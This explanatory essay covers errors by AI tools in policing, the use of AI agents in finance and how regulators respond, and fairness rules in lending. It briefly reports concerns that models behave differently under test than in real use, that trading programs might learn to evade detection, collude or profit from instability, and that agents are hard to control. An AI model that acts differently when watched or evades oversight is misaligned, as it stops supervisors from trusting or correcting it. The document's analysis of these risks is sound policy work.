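Sometimes the software makes a recognition error. In February 2026, a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread the licence plate of a couple's car. Officers held the couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back, and released them several minutes later when they realised the mistake. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) describes the case. The Institute is a law firm that represents Schott, so it has a side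 in this debate.

The camera misread the plate, but officers decided to draw their guns based on that reading. They might have caught the error before drawing them if they had compared the camera's photograph with the plate in front of them.

Reliable error rates for plate readers are hard to find. Foley Hoag's *Eyes On The Road* (2026) says older systems recognise characters with about 80 to 85 per cent accuracy and that machine learning has improved on this, but it relies on a company's web page from 2020. If 85 per cent applied to each character separately, a system would read a seven-character plate correctly only about a third of the time (0.85 to the power of 7). The figure may instead refer to whole plates, so it is a poor guide to how often police stop the wrong car.

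Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, was jailed after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition software that matched her to an image of a bank fraud suspect. One headline on the blog Boing Boing gives her time in jail as 108 days, and another as nearly six months. The software could only suggest a resemblance, but investigators chose to seek her arrest before checking where she had been. Her bank records later supported her account that she had been in Tennessee.

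A large photo collection makes such resemblances likely. If software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million (these numbers are also invented), searching 10 million photographs will produce about ten wrong people. Officers may find the result convincing because the software has picked the closest lookalike, so looking again at the same two photographs is a weak check.

The harm to Taki Allen, a 16-year-old in Baltimore County, Maryland, came instead from a failure to pass on the result of a human check. In October 2025 a system that scans school cameras for weapons wrongly identified his crisp packet as a gun. School security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal did not realise this and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police then handcuffed and searched Allen.

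More accurate software would have helped Lipps, Allen and the Arkansas couple, but not Gutierrez Lugo, whose plate the cameras had read correctly. It might even increase stops like his, because more complete travel records give police more journeys to question.

### The case for these tools

US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, says plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that their use is governed by strict policies and constitutional limits. One former official compared the pattern software to experienced agents, who had always formed hunches about vehicles and then found legal reasons to stop them. The comparison is reasonable for a single stop, but the software can examine journeys across the country, far more than the one road a roadside agent can watch.

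Some searches find serious crime. In an Oklahoma case, police stopped a woman, looked up her car's past movements without a warrant and found 91 pounds (41 kg) of methamphetamine. On 1 October 2026, federal judge Sara Hill ruled that the lookup was unconstitutional and that police had no good reason to prolong the stop, according to Pplware's *Como redes de câmaras inteligentes já ajudam a polícia a identificar condutores*. She excluded the drugs as evidence. The ruling does not bind other courts, and Flock expects a higher court to overturn it.

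Face recognition has also helped in major cases. In 2018, a gunman killed five people at a newspaper office in Annapolis, Maryland, and refused to identify himself. Police used the technology to find out who he was. This was a much safer use than the one in Lipps's case in Fargo, where the match determined whom police arrested. In Annapolis, police already had the gunman in custody and could take a clear photograph, so a wrong match would have given them the wrong name for a man they had already caught.

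## What firms and supervisors report, and the rules that followed

Supervisors can ask a bank or trading firm about things that market and loan records don't show, such as whether a person approved a decision. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have surveyed financial firms about AI four times, and published the latest results on 26 October 2026.

### How much firms let software decide

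Of the 196 firms that replied, 86 per cent used AI, compared with 75 per cent in 2024. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the rise is hard to interpret because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions both changed. Most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. The table shows how much authority these firms gave AI agents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

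| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within set limits | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm can appear in more than one row. Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two. Fewer than one firm in ten expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned uses, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

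The 2024 survey counted uses of AI instead of firms. About 55 per cent of uses involved some automated decision-making, and 2 per cent were fully autonomous, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The two figures of 2 per cent can't be compared, because the first is a share of firms and the second is a share of uses. A firm with 200 uses of AI, one of them fully autonomous, would be counted in the first figure, but only one of its 200 uses would be counted in the second.

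Neither figure measures how much money is at stake. Lewis Silkin notes that the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 62 per cent of the systems that firms rated as highly important. If one of the largest banks let agents trade freely, the share of firms granting broad autonomy would rise by only one percentage point.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Financial Times report. "AI" here presumably means newer systems such as language-model agents, because large trading firms have long let conventional programs place orders without a person approving each one.

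Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026. It found that 30 per cent already used AI agents and another 25 per cent were testing them, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. Some uses were related to trading, but the report does not give the number of agents that could place an order.

Most firms that met the Bank of England in late 2025 saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Firms have an obvious interest in saying so. More surprisingly, several said that they could no longer validate complex models by understanding how inputs led to outputs, and that the use of AI agents raised doubts about keeping a person involved in each decision. They wanted more testing and monitoring of results instead.

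Outside suppliers make this harder. They provided 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated as highly important, yet only 24 per cent of firms said they understood such systems in depth, 凤凰网 reports. Most relied on the supplier's assurances. One faulty update from a shared supplier could affect many firms at once, though sharing a supplier does not necessarily lead firms to make identical trades. Parliament has given regulators powers over critical suppliers, but in April 2026 the chair of its Treasury Committee complained that these were "sitting unused" (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*).

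### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for threats to the whole UK financial system. In May 2024 Jonathan Hall, an external member, gave a speech called *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) about trading programs that might one day choose and carry out their own strategies. He stressed that he was describing a possible future rather than the market at the time, and that the views were his own.

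Hall imagined two trading programs. The first looks for assets whose price differs from their value. It makes prices more accurate, so investors give it more money until much of the market depends on similar models. An event unlike any in their training data could then make many of them fail together. Hall compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders that almost collapsed in 1998. The second program forecasts other traders' orders. It might learn that unstable markets bring the biggest profits, and so make a shock worse. Hall cited Dou and colleagues' simulations as evidence that such programs could also learn to cooperate.

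He presented the danger of programs behaving alike as an intuition, and accepted that programs trained on different data could make the market more diverse, at least at first. But as he understood it, firms in practice used deep learning to find trading signals, then put those signals into simpler and more predictable programs.

In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found little sign that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as approving loans, or for core trading and investment (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). Firms had judged these systems too unpredictable and too hard to interpret for the gains to justify the risk. The committee concluded that advanced AI did not yet present systemic risk.

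The committee used "advanced AI" to mean complex deep learning, generative AI and agents, so its conclusion does not cover the simpler prediction models that many lenders and trading firms already use. It also does not cover harms that leave the financial system stable, such as a lender wrongly refusing thousands of good borrowers.

The committee also forecast that the risks would probably grow, perhaps rapidly. It reasoned that a firm deciding whether to use agents may not take into account the cost to others of markets that are "more prone to sharp movements". Such markets would be a side effect of each firm's pursuit of profit.

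In June, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden similarly said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She added that this could change quickly, and warned that agents reacting alike to the same trigger could amplify a fall in prices. She also doubted that a person could realistically check every action an agent takes, and said that supervisors may need "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks". Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) describes this as her first signal that AI needs its own regulation, though her wording was more tentative.

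The FCA was also divided, or at least changed its emphasis. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reports that in July Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, said the regulator would need greater authority to keep up with AI. Legal 500 reports that in October its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament that the priority was to make full use of its existing powers.

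The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control agents, both alone and in groups. It applies this lesson mainly to cyber-attacks and operational failures. According to Business Quarter, the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important financial functions limited, and wanted safeguards to grow with the authority that firms give them. The Bank's description of current trading therefore changed little between 2024 and 2026, while its forecasts became more urgent.

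### Halting a market, a program or an order

A circuit breaker pauses trading after a steep fall. This interrupts the loop in which one program's sales set off another's, and gives buyers time to find out whether anything has happened to justify the new price. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 halts all share trading for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, though nobody can tell how the market would have behaved without the halts.

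In January 2016, China's version stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market reached both limits on two of its first four trading days under the rule, and the authorities suspended it. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell early, because they may be unable to sell once trading stops. Trading programs could learn to do the same if halts are predictable.

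A circuit breaker also does not prevent harm that builds up without a crash. It would not stop the programs in Dou and colleagues' first simulation, whose restrained trading made prices move too little, or the races in London that cost investors a tiny amount on each trade.

A kill switch turns off one firm's trading program. It suits a malfunction like Knight Capital's, which lost the firm roughly $10 million a minute, provided somebody uses it in time. But the firm still holds whatever shares the program has bought, and if many firms switch off their programs at once, investors who need to sell may find no buyers. Breeden asks whether markets need a similar switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. That could contain herding that no single firm would notice, but someone would have to decide within minutes whether the models were faulty or the bad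 news was real.

Order limits reject an order that is too large or too far from the current price. Citigroup's controls blocked more than half of its trader's mistaken order, which is good evidence that such limits can work but let a lot through when they are loose. Order limits are much weaker against many small traders acting alike. If 10,000 accounts each have a $20,000 limit and their agents all sell the same share, they can sell $200 million of it without any account exceeding its limit.

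Some of the best evidence that a rule has worked comes from a problem unrelated to AI. In autumn 2022, UK pension funds that had invested with borrowed money had to sell government bonds as bond prices fell, and their sales pushed prices down further. Regulators then required these funds to hold enough cash or similar assets to survive a very severe fall. In the turmoil of early 2026, bond prices fell again as ten-year UK government bond yields rose by 0.74 percentage points, but the funds remained resilient. The FPC gives the new rules part of the credit, though it helped to make them and the 2022 shock was faster. The comparison still suggests a way to limit forced selling by AI programs, because a trader that does not need cash at once has less reason to sell into a crash.

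### Testing for herding and holding managers responsible

Past prices do not react to a program's orders, so Hall recommends that firms also test their programs in an artificial market that contains several learning programs. He also wants testers to search for inputs that make a program behave badly, because neural networks can react abruptly to tiny changes. A program that buys after a 4 per cent fall and after a 6 per cent fall might still sell heavily after a 5 per cent fall.

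Even a thorough test by one firm leaves out its rivals' programs, which are trade secrets. A supervisor is better placed to test programs together. The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on Project Logos, a simulated market in which AI agents manage investments. Breeden hopes it will show which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The results will be most useful if the agents resemble those that firms use, but firms may change theirs every few weeks. Breeden also notes evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

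Holding managers responsible gives them a reason to test before something goes wrong. Hall rejects the excuse that a complex program behaved differently from the simple explanation its manager relied on. The manager chose the complex program and is therefore responsible for the difference. The FCA takes a similar position, and in October 2026 it confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to serious AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. If firms recognise near misses and admit to them, the reports could reveal a dangerous pattern before it causes a crash.

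Holding individuals responsible works best when one firm's conduct caused the harm. Suppose 50 managers each approve a program that sells a modest amount after bad news. Each program is reasonable alone, but together they cause a crash. An investigator may find that no manager broke a rule, and a manager who is the only one to hold back will lose money without preventing the crash.

Hall also suggests that programs be trained to follow the regulators' rule book. This could discourage manipulation such as spoofing, but it would not discourage lawful side effects. He adds that testers would have to check whether a program follows the rules or has merely learned to avoid detection.

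Breeden raises the more ambitious possibility of putting public aims into the objective itself. A program might maximise

profit − λ × h,

where h measures its effect on the market's stability and λ sets how much that counts. If a trade earns $1,000 and has an h of 300, the program makes the trade when λ is 2 and refuses it when λ is 4. But h would itself be a proxy, and a program might find a way to harm the market that h fails to measure. A firm would also have little reason to choose a high λ unless its rivals had to do the same.

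### Looking for a fairer lending model

The side effects of a lender's model often fall on individual applicants, so the remedies are different. One is to look for a model that predicts repayment about as well as the current one but refuses fewer people from a disadvantaged group. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative.

The search for a less harmful rule comes from the doctrine of disparate impact. First, someone shows that a lender's neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender then has to show that the rule serves a legitimate business need. Even if it does, the lender can lose if another rule would meet that need with less harm.

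| Model | Yearly profit | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | $10 million | 60% | 40% |
| First alternative | $9.9 million | 59% | 50% |
| Second alternative | $8.5 million | 57% | 54% |

The first alternative halves the gap and costs the lender 1 per cent of its profit, so a lender would struggle to justify refusing it. The second almost closes the gap but costs 15 per cent of profit, and people who support the doctrine could disagree about whether the law should require it.

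The figures are also less certain than they look, because the lender has no repayment records for the additional people approved. A lender that tries 500 models will find some that look fair only by chance, so it should check the model it picks on applications it did not use in the search.

### The American dispute over disparate impact

A 2026 rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ended disparate impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The act now gives lenders much less reason to look for fairer models. Deliberately using a neutral fact as a substitute for race is still illegal, because that is intentional discrimination.

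The case for the rule begins with the act's wording, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics but does not mention effects. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims about housing in 2015 partly because of words in the housing law that do refer to effects. The Trump administration also argues that fear of such claims pushes businesses to take race into account, which discrimination law is supposed to prevent. For example, a lender searching for a fairer model has to compare results by race.

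Opponents have challenged the rule in court. Defenders of the doctrine point out that congressional reports from the 1970s expected courts to consider effects in lending, as they already did in employment, and that federal regulations recognised such claims for decades. They also argue that a model has no intentions, so a law that covers only intentional discrimination will miss most of the harm that a model causes by accident. This seems right about side effects, but it does not settle what Congress meant in the 1970s. Since 2024, US courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so the judges will reach their own view.

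The rule does not end every such claim, because the housing law still applies to mortgages and states can depart from the federal approach. Illinois did so with a law of July 2026, and Massachusetts had already required yearly tests for unfair effects in its settlement with Earnest. A lender that operates nationally may therefore keep testing its models.

### Reasons for refusal and review by a person

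US lenders must still give the main reasons for refusing credit. This helps an applicant whose file contains a mistake, but it is less useful when a flexible model combines several facts. Suppose a model refuses people who have both a short credit history and heavy debts, but accepts people with only one of these. Either fact could count as the reason, and the applicant needs to change only one. If the lender lists only the short history, the applicant may spend years building a longer one when paying off a debt would have been enough.

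A lender can also give an accurate reason for refusing a loan when the rule behind the refusal is bad. If its model penalises short credit histories too heavily, the lender will correctly give "short credit history" as the reason in its letter, but the applicant still won't get the loan.

New EU consumer credit rules go further. From 20 November 2026, they apply to most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. When a lender assesses someone automatically, the applicant can ask for a person to explain the assessment, hear their side and review the decision. This can help someone with unusual circumstances, such as a nurse whose income fell during a year of parental leave. A reviewer who sees only the same file and score will have little to add, and one with wide discretion may add their own prejudices. The right also helps only applicants who use it. If 50 of 1,000 refused applicants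 ask for a review and 10 succeed, the other 990 are still refused.

The rules also address loans that are profitable for the lender but harmful to the borrower. A lender may normally approve a loan only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed, and each country must take measures against excessive interest rates. Some people who would have repaid an expensive loan may therefore not get one. The rules are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent more harm than they cause.

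The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds duties for systems it calls high-risk, including software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Developers of these systems will have to check the training data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not comply while the technical standards were unfinished. Critics answered that people would go without the protection until then.

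### Police forecasts that lawmakers have banned

Since February 2025, the same act has banned police from using AI to estimate a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling here means automatically processing personal data to judge someone's characteristics or behaviour. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

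The ban targets the mistake of treating someone as a suspect because they resemble past offenders. It generally does not apply to forecasts about places, so the feedback loop in patrols can continue. It might not have covered the first version of Chicago's list either, because that model estimated who would be murdered, and police only later used the names to look for suspects. The act classes software that estimates a person's risk of becoming a victim as high-risk, along with several other police uses, and the duties for these also start on 2 December 2027.

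Some US cities have banned forecasts about places as well. Santa Cruz in California, an early customer of PredPol, banned them in 2020, and Oakland did in 2021. A ban removes any bias the software adds, but officers who still use the same arrest records to decide where to patrol can repeat the same errors, as the older mapping methods did in the Baltimore simulation. A ban would reduce the bias more reliably if police also weighted their records to account for the number of patrols.

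The bans probably explain little of the software's decline, because most of the departments that answered The Markup had already stopped using PredPol.

### Checking a match before an arrest

The most promising rule for face recognition is that police need evidence beyond a match before they arrest anyone. Detroit's police accepted this rule in a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom officers had wrongly arrested after a false match. They also agreed not to put a matched person in a photo lineup without independent evidence against that person.

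The restriction on photographs matters because the software picks people who look like the culprit. Suppose a search produces the right person and ten lookalikes. A witness would pick out the right person 90 per cent of the time, but would also accept each lookalike 80 per cent of the time if shown that face. If the witness accepts a face chosen at random from the eleven, the chance that it belongs to the culprit is

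0.9 / (0.9 + 10 × 0.8),

or about 10 per cent, hardly better than the 9 per cent before the witness looked. Now suppose that police check phone records instead, and that these place the culprit near the scene 90 per cent of the time but an innocent lookalike only 1 per cent of the time. A positive result then raises the chance to 0.9 / (0.9 + 10 × 0.01), or 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a second piece of evidence helps only if it does not depend on the person's face. A check like this of her bank records would probably have spared Angela Lipps from jail.

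From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require at least two people to confirm a match from remote face recognition before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police. The act also forbids police from basing a decision that harms someone solely on such a match. This rule is closer to Detroit's and should prevent more wrongful arrests than a second look at the same photographs, which adds little.
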